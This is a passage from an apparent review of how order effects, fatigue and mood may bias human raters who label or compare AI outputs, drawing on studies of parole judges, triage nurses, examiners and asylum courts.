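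These results fit the diffusion model from the previous section. Expecting a streak to end moves the starting point toward one answer, which matters most when the evidence is weak or the person stops early. Umpires showed the largest effect on close pitches, and loan officers who spent longer on an application showed a smaller one. Both conditions would apply to raters who hurry through pairs of similar quality, so the effect would be strongest there.

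### Fewer offensive labels later in the batch

Labels may also change gradually over a session. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed 44,550 annotations from 908 people, who each received 50 tweets and judged whether they contained hate speech or offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labelled "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive".

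The study doesn't show that position caused the decline. The researchers divided 3,000 tweets at random into 60 batches and put each batch in a random order, but everyone who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order. The comparison is therefore between the 60 tweets that came first in their batches and 60 different tweets that came last, and the last ones may have been milder. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation could explain the slopes.

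The fixed order also makes the result look more certain than it is. About 15 people judged each tweet, and their answers partly reflect that tweet's content, so they aren't 15 independent pieces of evidence about position. The published standard errors are about the size expected from 44,550 independent annotations. If answers about the same tweet correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure), the margins of error would more than double. The decline in "offensive" labels would still be statistically significant, but the decline in "hate speech" labels would not.

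The researchers tested five screen layouts with two labels and found a significant decline in five of the ten combinations. No theory they considered explains why the decline appeared in those five. They lean towards fatigue or boredom because the workload was about the same in every layout. But the order was fixed, so every rater saw the same tweets before any given one, and the researchers can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of contrast, assimilation or learning.

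### When examples become rare

Another explanation for such a decline is that people adjust their idea of "offensive" to what they have been seeing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on this kind of adjustment, each with 21 to 91 Harvard students.

The first experiment used 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue. Students saw each dot for half a second and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". Half the dots shown to one group came from the blue end throughout, while for the other group that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

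The shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people's concept of blue narrowed.

The same thing happened with less visual material in the last experiment, in which 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% of the total, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

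A later conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports that the colour result replicated in two experiments. It also reports changes in how similar the colours looked to people who were not categorising them, so the shift may involve perception as well as the choice of label.

When blue dots become rare, people call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Error-minimising models of categorisation predict the reverse, because a doubtful dot is then probably purple and someone trying to make few mistakes should say "blue" less. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reviews the explanation that people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by how it ranks among recent items. When nearly everything is purple, an in-between dot is bluer than most of the dots seen recently. In support,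 the paper cites a 2022 study in which extending the range of the rare category, so that the ambiguous items kept the same relative position, reduced or removed the effect. It also cites exceptions. The shift seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which a purely statistical adjustment doesn't explain.

This could matter for safety labels, because successful training makes harmful outputs rarer. The invented rater from the previous section has a criterion for "harmful" of 1, halfway between the average harmless output and the average harmful one. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, this rater flags 500. Training then reduces the number of harmful outputs to 60. With the same criterion, the rater flags 200. If the criterion drops to 0.5, the rater flags 346, of which 290 are harmless. The developer would see the number of flagged outputs fall by less than a third,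 when the number of harmful outputs had fallen by 88%. All the raters working on those outputs see the same scarcity, so their criteria would tend to shift together.

It is unknown whether professional raters would shift this much. They work from written definitions of harm, which the students lacked. The experiments also tested only a single sitting, while an AI's outputs improve over months.

The narrowing result also suggests another reading of the tweet data. Annotators labelled more than half of the tweets offensive, so offensive language was presumably much more common in the task than in their daily lives. Their concept of it may have narrowed over the 50 tweets even if they weren't tired.

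### Feedback that depends on the learner

Before RLHF, researchers found a related effect in people who trained an AI by praising or punishing its actions one at a time. Most algorithms for this kind of training assumed that a person's feedback on an action depended only on the action and the situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with a virtual dog.

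Online participants taught the dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They gave feedback after every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog made three scripted trips. On the first two it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. On the third it always behaved passably, avoiding the green squares but taking a detour. The researchers compared the groups' feedback on the first step of that third trip, which was identical for everyone.

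| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Passable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Participants rewarded the step if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. (The difference between the passable and good groups was not statistically significant.) This looks like contrast, but it is also a sensible way to teach. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as a statement about progress:

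feedback ≈ value of this action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

If feedback equals an action's value minus the average value of the learner's current behaviour, an action worth 6 points should get +1 when the learner averages 5 and −2 when it has improved to 8. The formula also explains why trainers give less praise as a learner improves, since the difference shrinks to zero once the learner always picks the good action. Trainer fatigue is the obvious alternative explanation.

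*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) based a deep-learning method on COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can perform poorly under three kinds of feedback, including the kind it was designed for, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

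RLHF used comparisons instead. A rater comparing two outputs has seen the same earlier items before judging either, so their expectations of the AI should affect both. The dog experiment is more relevant to thumbs-up ratings of single replies. A user used to a better chatbot may reject a reply that would have pleased them a year earlier, and a reward model trained on both ratings would treat them as conflicting opinions about the same quality.

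### Comparisons of AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether one comparison of AI outputs changes a human rater's next comparison. In the closest work from 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but the retest did not examine what they had seen just beforehand. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, varied the preceding items, but the judges were AI models, whose earlier verdicts in a conversation shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average.

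If an excellent pair makes both outputs in the next pair look worse by the same amount, the rater's preference between them doesn't change. The gambler's fallacy can still change it, because it affects the choice itself. A rater who has picked the left-hand output four times in a row may feel that the right is due. Mathur and colleagues found their strongest negative correlation in another task with two options, choosing which of two events came first. If the developer randomises which output appears on each side, though, this habit only shrinks the learned gap, as lapses do.

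Attribute reweighting, a change in how much each quality counts in a rater's judgment, would do more damage. A rater who has just seen three replies with invented facts may check the next pair more carefully and give accuracy more weight, while three cold replies to distressed users may lead the same rater to give more weight to warmth. If all raters saw the queue in the same order, either change could reverse the majority's choice on pairs where one reply is more accurate and the other is warmer.

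Earlier items can also improve a judgment. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) had workers rate the emotion in short clips of people talking about their lives. Some workers heard the clips in random order, and others heard each speaker's clips in sequence. The second group agreed with each other less, but their average ratings were closer to the speakers' own ratings because they could use the earlier clips to interpret the later ones.

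A simple classifier predicted the labels from random order more easily when the task was to judge how positive or negative a speaker felt. It processed one clip at a time, as those workers had heard them. A developer who chose the labelling method by agreement, or by how well a model could learn the labels, would have picked random order, even though its labels were further from what the speakers reported feeling. Raters who judge the tenth reply in a long conversation similarly need to have read the first nine, but replies from an unrelated conversation don't help them.

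## Do tired raters judge differently?

People make at least three separate claims about how tiredness affects judgment, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that attention lapses during long, monotonous work. The second is that after many decisions people fall back on a default, such as the safest answer or their usual one. The third and most ambitious is that willpower is a limited supply, so any act of self-control leaves less for the next.

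The claims predict different mistakes. A rater whose attention lapses misses an invented date in a reply. A rater who falls back on a default skims both replies and picks the longer one. If effort used up willpower, a rater would also judge worse after an hour of demanding, unrelated work.

The evidence is strongest for attention lapses. In the visual tasks described earlier, McCarley and Yamani found more lapses by the end of a session, and the online replication found the same increase. But these vigilance tasks are monotonous by design, while a rater who compares chatbot replies gets something new to read every few minutes. The closest match in AI work is probably safety labelling, where a rater may read a hundred harmless outputs for every harmful one.

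### The parole judges

The most famous evidence that tired people fall back on default choices comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges spent about six minutes on each case, and two food breaks split their day into three sessions. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%.

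Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. The number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did, which hints that deciding cases tired the judges more than the passage of time. This evidence is weak, though, because the two measures were closely correlated.

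The explanation works only if the prisoners who appeared late were similar to those who appeared early. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that they weren't. People involved in the hearings had told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and these prisoners win parole less often. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but they didn't report whether it was still as large.

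The fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who never gets tired, to see how much of the fall would appear anyway. The simulated judge hears cases in random order, and 36% of them deserve a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings take longer, as they did in the real hearings. Each session lasts an hour, and the judge doesn't start a case that would run over.

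When five minutes are left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Among the cases that fit, the favourable share is

0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%

The rate has fallen from 36% to 13% even though the judge's standards haven't changed. The long case that didn't fit opens the next session, which raises the rate after the break.

This judge has to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about a case before it began. When the simulated judge had no foresight, the fall was only about 15 percentage points. It occurred because Glöckner copied the original researchers' decision to drop the last 5% of the data from each session, and those cases are disproportionately long, favourable ones. The simulation also started sessions at about 45% instead of 65%. Glöckner concludes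 that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, which leaves some of the pattern unexplained.

Two of the original researchers and their colleagues collected 804 further rulings from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The chance of parole fell from 60% to around 30% over a session, about half the original drop. Prisoners who appeared later were again less likely to have a lawyer, and those with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. But the decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. Glöckner's explanation implies that cases would be shorter late in a session, but they were not. A smaller decline remained when the researchers left out the last three cases.

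So the order of cases probably did affect the rulings, but by less than the famous figure suggests. It is less clear that tiredness was the reason, because hunger and bad moods also build up between breaks. The two studies also measured slightly different things, because Danziger and colleagues counted postponements as rejections (nearly half of the total), while Meier and colleagues left them out of their main analysis. Meier and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite pattern, in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants than to later ones.

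### Willpower as a fuel

Psychologists call the fuel theory ego depletion. In a typical experiment, half the participants do a task that requires self-control while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second, unrelated task, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it. Danziger and colleagues drew on this theory when they suggested that a food break might restore the judges through rest, a better mood or more glucose.

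The theory did badly in a 2016 replication that Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran in 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants. Glöckner reports that "depleted" participants and the others differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen depleted participant would do worse than a randomly chosen other participant about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

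The replication may have used the wrong task. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had published some of the earlier research on depletion, led another test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants, in which each laboratory used one of two procedures. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, again not significant, and the data were four times more likely under no effect than under an effect of the expected size. An exploratory analysis did find a larger effect among people who said they felt more tired.

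These experiments make it hard to believe that exerting self-control for a few minutes noticeably impairs what a person does next, but they are much less informative about how a rater judges in the sixth hour of work.

### Defaults without depletion

A tired person may rely on defaults without having run out of anything. If thinking feels more costly, it makes sense to do less of it. Economists call the general idea rational inattention: people gather information until the effort outweighs the likely benefit. For a choice between two options, the standard model gives

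log-odds of picking A = log(usual share of A / usual share of B) + (value of A − value of B) / cost of information

The first term is the rater's habit, and the second is the evidence about this pair. As information takes more effort to gather, the evidence counts for less, so the rater relies more on habit.

Suppose a rater picks the longer of two replies 60% of the time overall, and in one pair the shorter reply is better by 1 point. (These numbers are invented, and the habit is held fixed.) If the cost of information is 0.5, the rater picks the shorter reply 83% of the time. At a cost of 1 that falls to 64%, and at a cost of 4 it falls to 46%, so the rater picks the worse reply more often than not. A reward model fitted to such labels would learn to favour longer replies.

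### Nurses on the telephone

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used this theory to predict how tired nurses would behave. The nurses worked for Sweden's medical advice line, where they rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). A typical shift of six to eight hours included about 21 calls.

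The full dataset covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan, and a journal accepted both, before they had access to this dataset. They developed the plan on an earlier set of about 200,000 calls from the same service.

The main comparison used the overlap between shifts from 1pm to 5pm, when nurses who had started in the morning worked alongside nurses who had just arrived. The morning group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon group. The same nurses worked both kinds of shift at different times. Calls reached the available nurses in an essentially random order, so the two groups spoke to similar patients at the same time of day.

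The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, during busy stretches. They predicted for both comparisons that tired nurses would more often choose their default, the rating they most often gave for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen is a safe choice when a nurse hasn't asked enough questions to rule out something serious.

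| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of being more tired (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning or afternoon shift | Choosing the default | 6,158 | Odds × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Morning or afternoon shift | Urgency | 9,648 | +0.05 standard deviations (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before or after a break | Choosing the default | 2,779 | Odds × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
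| Before or after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.103 to 0.020) | 48 |

A Bayes factor of 22 here means the data were 22 times more likely if tiredness had no effect than if it had an effect in the predicted direction. All four tests favoured no effect, and both estimates from the break comparison were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

However, the Bayes factors make the result look more decisive than it is. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a particular alternative. According to the published plan, the alternative here was a bell curve of possible effects with a standard deviation of 10, although ratings only run from 0 to 4. Almost any realistic result fits "no effect" better than that alternative. The researchers had planned to be able to detect effects of about 0.28 points. By a rough calculation, an alternative based on effects of that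 size would change the Bayes factor in the second row of the table from 22 in favor of no effect to about 1.4 in favor of an effect, which is hardly evidence either way.

The intervals are more useful, and suggest that six extra hours of work raised urgency by at most about a seventh of a point. A nurse who chose the default on 48% of calls when fresh would choose it on no more than about 53% when tired. Fatigue may have some effect, but it would be much smaller than the drop reported in the original parole study.

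The study has other limits. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt. They also used software that guides them through a patient's symptoms, which may prevent some shortcuts. Neither prediction was about accuracy, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average rating.

### How a shift can look tiring

Many studies use the time of day as a stand-in for tiredness, a method that would have produced evidence of decision fatigue in the same nurses. Andersson and colleagues found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight. People who phone at midnight, when local clinics are closed, have different problems from people who phone at breakfast, so this rise doesn't show that tired nurses are more cautious. Nurses who took calls from the same pool of patients at the same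 hour gave similar ratings however long they had worked.

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives), which patients often ask for, and fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs, which prevent future illness and which a doctor has to remember to bring up.

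For every 15 additional patients a doctor had seen that day, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7%. The odds fell by 21.9% for statins and 25.0% for osteoporosis drugs. All three results replicated in data from an earlier period. The odds showed no clear change for opioids. They fell instead of rising for benzodiazepines, but that result did not replicate.

The findings are consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a change in the mix of patients is more plausible. In an invented example, doctors prescribe antibiotics to 2% of people who come for check-ups and 20% of people with a sudden illness. If half the morning's patients are suddenly ill, 11% of the morning's patients get antibiotics. If that share rises to 80% later in the day, 16.4% of the later patients get them, even though the doctors treat each kind of patient the same way. Check-ups are also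 a natural occasion to discuss statins, so the same change in patients would make statin prescriptions fall.

Maier and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. The raw rate of antibiotic prescriptions rose from 10% for a doctor's first patient to 16.6% for the fortieth, while the adjusted result implies a rise to only about 12%. Better information about the patients might or might not have reduced the rise further.

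Late positions in a queue can also come from unusual days. The doctors recorded an average of about 15 appointments a day, so only very busy days had a fortieth patient, and appointments on those days may be short and simple. The parole data had a similar problem, since only sessions with many quick rulings reached the highest positions. Anyone who compares a rater's first and hundredth items should check whether only the fast raters reached a hundred.

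Flexible analysis makes such patterns easier to find. Andersson and colleagues point out that researchers seldom have a clear prediction about what tired people will do, but can usually explain a result afterwards. Researchers have interpreted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer operations, fewer paroles and higher urgency ratings as signs of fatigue. Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but a researcher who can decide after seeing the data which choice was the "easy" one could call most trends fatigue. Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%.

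### People who score for a living

Language examiners' work is closer to AI rating, because they apply written criteria to one answer after another, often all day.

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, compared 72 raters of the speaking section of TOEFL iBT, a test of English, under four conditions that differed in shift length and in how long raters scored without a break. They scored about 14,000 recorded answers, of which 5,446 already had an agreed reference score.

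Accuracy was high overall. Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. A six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency of the four conditions.

This is stronger evidence about quality than a trend in the ratings alone, because reference scores show whether raters were making more mistakes. It is consistent with the nurse study, since longer work could increase errors in both directions, which would lower accuracy without changing the average.

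A much smaller study did find that scores were higher later in a session. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020) asked four experienced teachers to mark and comment on the same 28 English essays in three hours. Two teachers marked the essays in order and two in reverse, so the late essays differed between the pairs. The last 12 essays each teacher marked still received higher scores than the first 16, and the final four received the highest scores and the fewest comments.

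The teachers may have written fewer comments because they were putting in less effort. That could also explain the higher scores, if a marker who looks less closely finds fewer mistakes. But four teachers are too few to show what markers generally do, and they might have become more lenient for another reason, such as getting used to a common error.

Other studies of examiners and raters conflict. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe one in which three essay markers worked for four hours and reported being tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. They also describe a 1955 experiment in which fatigue didn't make people's ratings less reliable, but the task was very simple and took only 20 minutes.

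Quality can also stay steady over much longer periods. *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, a 2017 paper by Kenji Hata and colleagues, studied nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers had repeated the same kind of task for weeks or months, and their quality remained very stable. The researchers could predict a worker's long-term quality from the first five tasks. When they changed the quality required for acceptance, workers didn't adjust, and those who fell below the requirement tended to leave.

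This is good evidence against a slow decline over months, and it suggests that the choice of rater matters more than how long they have done the job. It is weaker evidence against decline within a single day, because Mechanical Turk workers choose their own hours and can stop when they get tired, while a contractor with a fixed shift may have to continue. The tasks were also short, so workers had less to skip.

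### Long AI outputs

The fuel theory is the least worrying of the three claims for developers. Attention lapses and defaults could both affect ratings, but no one knows how large the effect is in people who compare long AI outputs.

If tired raters become more lenient towards everything, as the four teachers may have done, fatigue would distort single ratings more than comparisons. The decline in "offensive" labels that Beck and colleagues found could be an example, though it has other possible explanations.

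Skipped work is a bigger concern. A nurse has to talk to a caller before giving a rating, and a bad mistake may harm someone. A rater can choose between two 800-word replies after reading only the first paragraph of each, and often nobody will notice. So raters may not stay as steady as the nurses did, particularly where a vendor pays by the item.

Tired raters would also skip some checks more than others. A rater can see at a glance that a reply is warm or well formatted, but may have to look something up to find a factual error. If tiredness makes effort harder, raters' judgments of factual accuracy should suffer first.

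Suppose output A is accurate but blunt, and output B is warm but contains a factual error. Raters who check the facts pick A 90% of the time, and those who don't pick it 20% of the time. Rested raters check 80% of pairs, so A wins

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

If tired raters check only 40% of pairs, A's share falls to 48%, and the majority favours the reply with the error. Their labels would look as if accuracy had become less important to them, even if they all cared about it as much as they did in the morning.

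These percentages are invented, and none of the studies above tested for this pattern. A vendor could test for it by overlapping raters' shifts, as the nurses' shifts did. Raters who had just started and raters near the end of their day would compare the same pairs at the same hour, and in some pairs one reply would contain a known factual error. If tiredness makes people skip checks, the two groups should differ most on pairs where the reply with the error is more pleasant to read.

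## Do mood and distress change what raters prefer?

A rater in a low mood may judge an output differently even after reading all of it carefully, whereas a tired rater may read too little of it. The leading account of how mood could have this effect is called feelings as information. When people evaluate something, they often ask themselves, without quite noticing, how they feel about it, and they can mistake a mood they already had for part of their reaction. A rater in a low mood may then be slightly irritated by a reply that seemed fine the day before.

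The effect should disappear once people notice where the mood came from. A rater who blames a headache for feeling irritable has no reason to blame the reply. In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore add that emotions mislead people less than moods do, because an emotion usually has an obvious object. They suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into irritability with no clear cause. If so, an abusive message could distort a rater's judgments more later in the shift than on the next item.

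### A strange room and the weather

Schwarz and Clore first tested the idea in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). The rival explanation at the time was that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, in which case it shouldn't matter whether people know why they are sad.

In the first experiment, 61 students wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their lives and then rated their satisfaction with life. They sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some students that the room had made others feel depressed, told some that it had made others feel elated, and told the rest nothing. Among students who had written about a sad event, those who could blame the room for their mood reported more satisfaction than those told nothing, and those who thought the room should have cheered them up reported less. Among students who had written about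 a happy event, the description of the room made no such difference.

In the second experiment, interviewers phoned 84 people, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a rainy spell. They pretended to be calling from out of town. Some didn't mention the weather, some asked about it in passing, and some said they were studying how weather affects mood. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but only if the interviewer hadn't brought up the weather.

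Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. That is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points, on the same scale, between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in the past year.

### Larger samples

The phone study divided its 84 people among six conditions, or about 14 in each, which was typical for studies of mood and life satisfaction. Lucas (2018) reports in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* that these studies averaged just 11 people per group and found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations.

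Lucas considers those effects too big to be plausible. The experimenter changes people's mood, which then changes their judgment, so the effect on judgment should be smaller than the effect on mood. For example, if satisfaction falls by 0.3 (an invented figure) standard deviations for each standard deviation that mood falls, a sad memory that lowers mood by one standard deviation should lower satisfaction by only 0.3. But the published effects on judgment were at least as large as the usual effects on mood.

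Small samples help explain this. With 11 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be large whatever the true effect is.

In 2017, Yap and colleagues published nine replications of this kind of experiment, with five to ten times as many people as the originals. Most of the effects weren't significant. Lucas gives the combined effect as about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original experiments. At that size, a random person in the happier group would report higher satisfaction than a random person in the sadder group 54% of the time, compared with 76% for the 1983 weather effect.

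The weather result has held up less well. Lucas and Lawless (2013) found no sign that weather affected life satisfaction among almost a million US residents, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. Simonsohn also cites an Australian study with 90,000 observations that found an effect close to zero.

Differences in method might explain these failures. The original study used carefully chosen days, while the large surveys used the whole year. But Simonsohn points out that the original difference came from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which resembled the days before them, and not from higher satisfaction on the first days of spring. The Australians had also answered many other questions first, and might already have attributed their mood to one of those. The students in 1983, though, had presumably also judged many things that day before they were phoned.

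Schwarz's better objection is that the 1983 study was about people mistaking the source of their mood, and the large surveys didn't measure mood. The surveys found that weather hardly affected people's answers, but that could be because it hardly changes anyone's mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could still be right. Yap and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they were about mood itself, and they suggest a small effect at most.

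### Other judgments

Life satisfaction may be unusually stable. Lucas describes a three-month study by Michael Eid and Ed Diener in which people's moods changed considerably but their life satisfaction did not. Raters judge AI outputs rather than people's lives, so findings about life satisfaction may not apply to them.

Some other judgments are stable too. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) found that putting people in a good or bad mood had little or no effect on their answers about their working conditions, health and personality. Mood may have affected a few individual questions, such as whether people had too much to do, but with so many tests, some would look significant by chance.

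Other evidence suggests that mood does affect judgment. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which those in better moods judged pleasant things to be more likely, even when the judgment had nothing to do with them. The studies used people's natural moods, so lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people could explain some of the pattern. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* (2019) is harder to explain that way, because the researchers induced sadness in some participants. Sad participants found the experiment's cues less pleasant and were more likely to read an ambiguous cue as a sign of punishment. If this carries over to rating, mood would matter most for borderline outputs.

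Sometimes a bad mood raises ratings or a good mood lowers them. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged funny film clips to be better after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. In another, people who sat in a pleasant room rated their lives higher but their housing lower, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. So a rater who has just read something upsetting might find an ordinary reply cold, or might find it a relief.

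An effect of 0.15 could still matter for safety labels. The hypothetical rater described earlier flags 193 of 1,000 outputs as harmful, though only 50 are. If a bad mood makes every output seem 0.15 points more harmful, the rater flags 232, catching about two more harmful outputs and flagging 37 more harmless ones. In a paired comparison, the shift would cancel out because it would affect both outputs equally.

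### Hot days and asylum judges

Kahneman gave hot weather as an example of a shared influence, since it supposedly makes judges harsher. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) reported this effect among US immigration judges in about 207,000 asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. When it was 10°F warmer outside, judges granted asylum about 1.1 percentage points less often, a fall of 6.55% from the average rate, although the courtrooms had air conditioning. Heyes and Saberian thought the result fitted earlier evidence that temperature affects mood and willingness to take risks.

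The legal scholar Holger Spamann checked their data in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”* (2022). He found that they had matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, to the weather in Arlington, Texas, and had averaged temperatures over working hours in Greenwich time instead of local time. They had also left out 2001 for lack of pollution data. More than a quarter of the cases they counted as decisions were ones that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, so no judge had decided them.

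| Sample | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, as published | 206,924 | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| 2000–2004, corrected | 138,938 | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |
| 1990–2019, without Chinese applicants | 561,132 | +0.29 | −0.10 to 0.74 |

Spamann's intervals are wide because cases in the same city share the same weather and so aren't independent evidence. Over the full thirty years, the estimate has the opposite sign, and its interval excludes the original effect. Spamann also found no effect of temperature on criminal sentences in US federal courts.

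In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022), Heyes and Saberian conceded errors but maintained that the main result was about the same size as before. The size held only because they now left out Chinese applicants, a quarter of the cases, on the grounds that a special law gave judges less discretion over most of them. *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman, 2025) checked this and found that judges differed just as widely on Chinese applicants as on everyone else. Roodman sides firmly with Spamann and concludes that the original finding came from some form of selective reporting, such as publication bias.

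Temperature might still affect some courts' decisions. Roodman mentions a study in Texas that found fewer dismissals on days above 90°F and one in India that found more convictions on hotter days, while an Australian study found essentially no effect. Even a solid temperature effect would not show that mood was the reason.

In the asylum data, the difference between judges is undisputed and much larger than the estimated effect of heat. Spamann reports that, after adjusting for the kinds of cases they heard, judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles of leniency differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original estimate for a ten-degree rise in temperature was about one point.

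### Mood in paid online work

In 2019 Zhuang and Gadiraju studied mood among crowd workers who did short information-finding tasks. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), they found no direct link between mood and accuracy, although workers in a pleasant mood saw more benefit in doing the tasks. But in a later experiment with 600 online workers, who did their tasks by chatting with a program, those in pleasant moods produced results over 20% better.

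Both findings are hard to interpret, because someone who arrives in a good mood may also have slept better or have a quieter room. For example, *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* reports three experiments in which workers did better on creative tasks when the researchers had made them happy, but workers who merely said they were happy did worse. A vendor that screened raters for cheerfulness could therefore end up with worse raters.

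None of these tasks measured preferences. A worker who finds the right phone number less often is making more mistakes, but hasn't necessarily changed their view of what makes a good reply.

### A preference for comfort

The effects of passing moods may also be a poor guide to the effects of reading about abuse and suicide for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this sustained strain makes raters favour replies that immediately acknowledge a user's feelings, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion, and stay with it for a long time before suggesting what to do. They call this style "survival level emotional authenticity".

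Suppose a user writes that their father died last week and that they can't sleep. One reply has five sentences about the loss, while another has one, then explains what often helps with sleep and when to see a doctor. If the hypothesis is right, raters under strain will choose the first reply more often than they would after a month of ordinary work. This would be attribute reweighting, because they would be giving more weight to comfort and less to advice.

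Distress could affect raters' comparisons in two ways. It could come directly from the material they compare, because users write to chatbots about self-harm, abuse and violence. Raters' choices should then change within a session as upsetting prompts become more common. Distress could also carry over from earlier work, such as when someone labels harmful content for a safety team and later compares chatbot replies for the same vendor. Changes in a rater's choices should then track past assignments, possibly with a delay, even if the current prompts are harmless.

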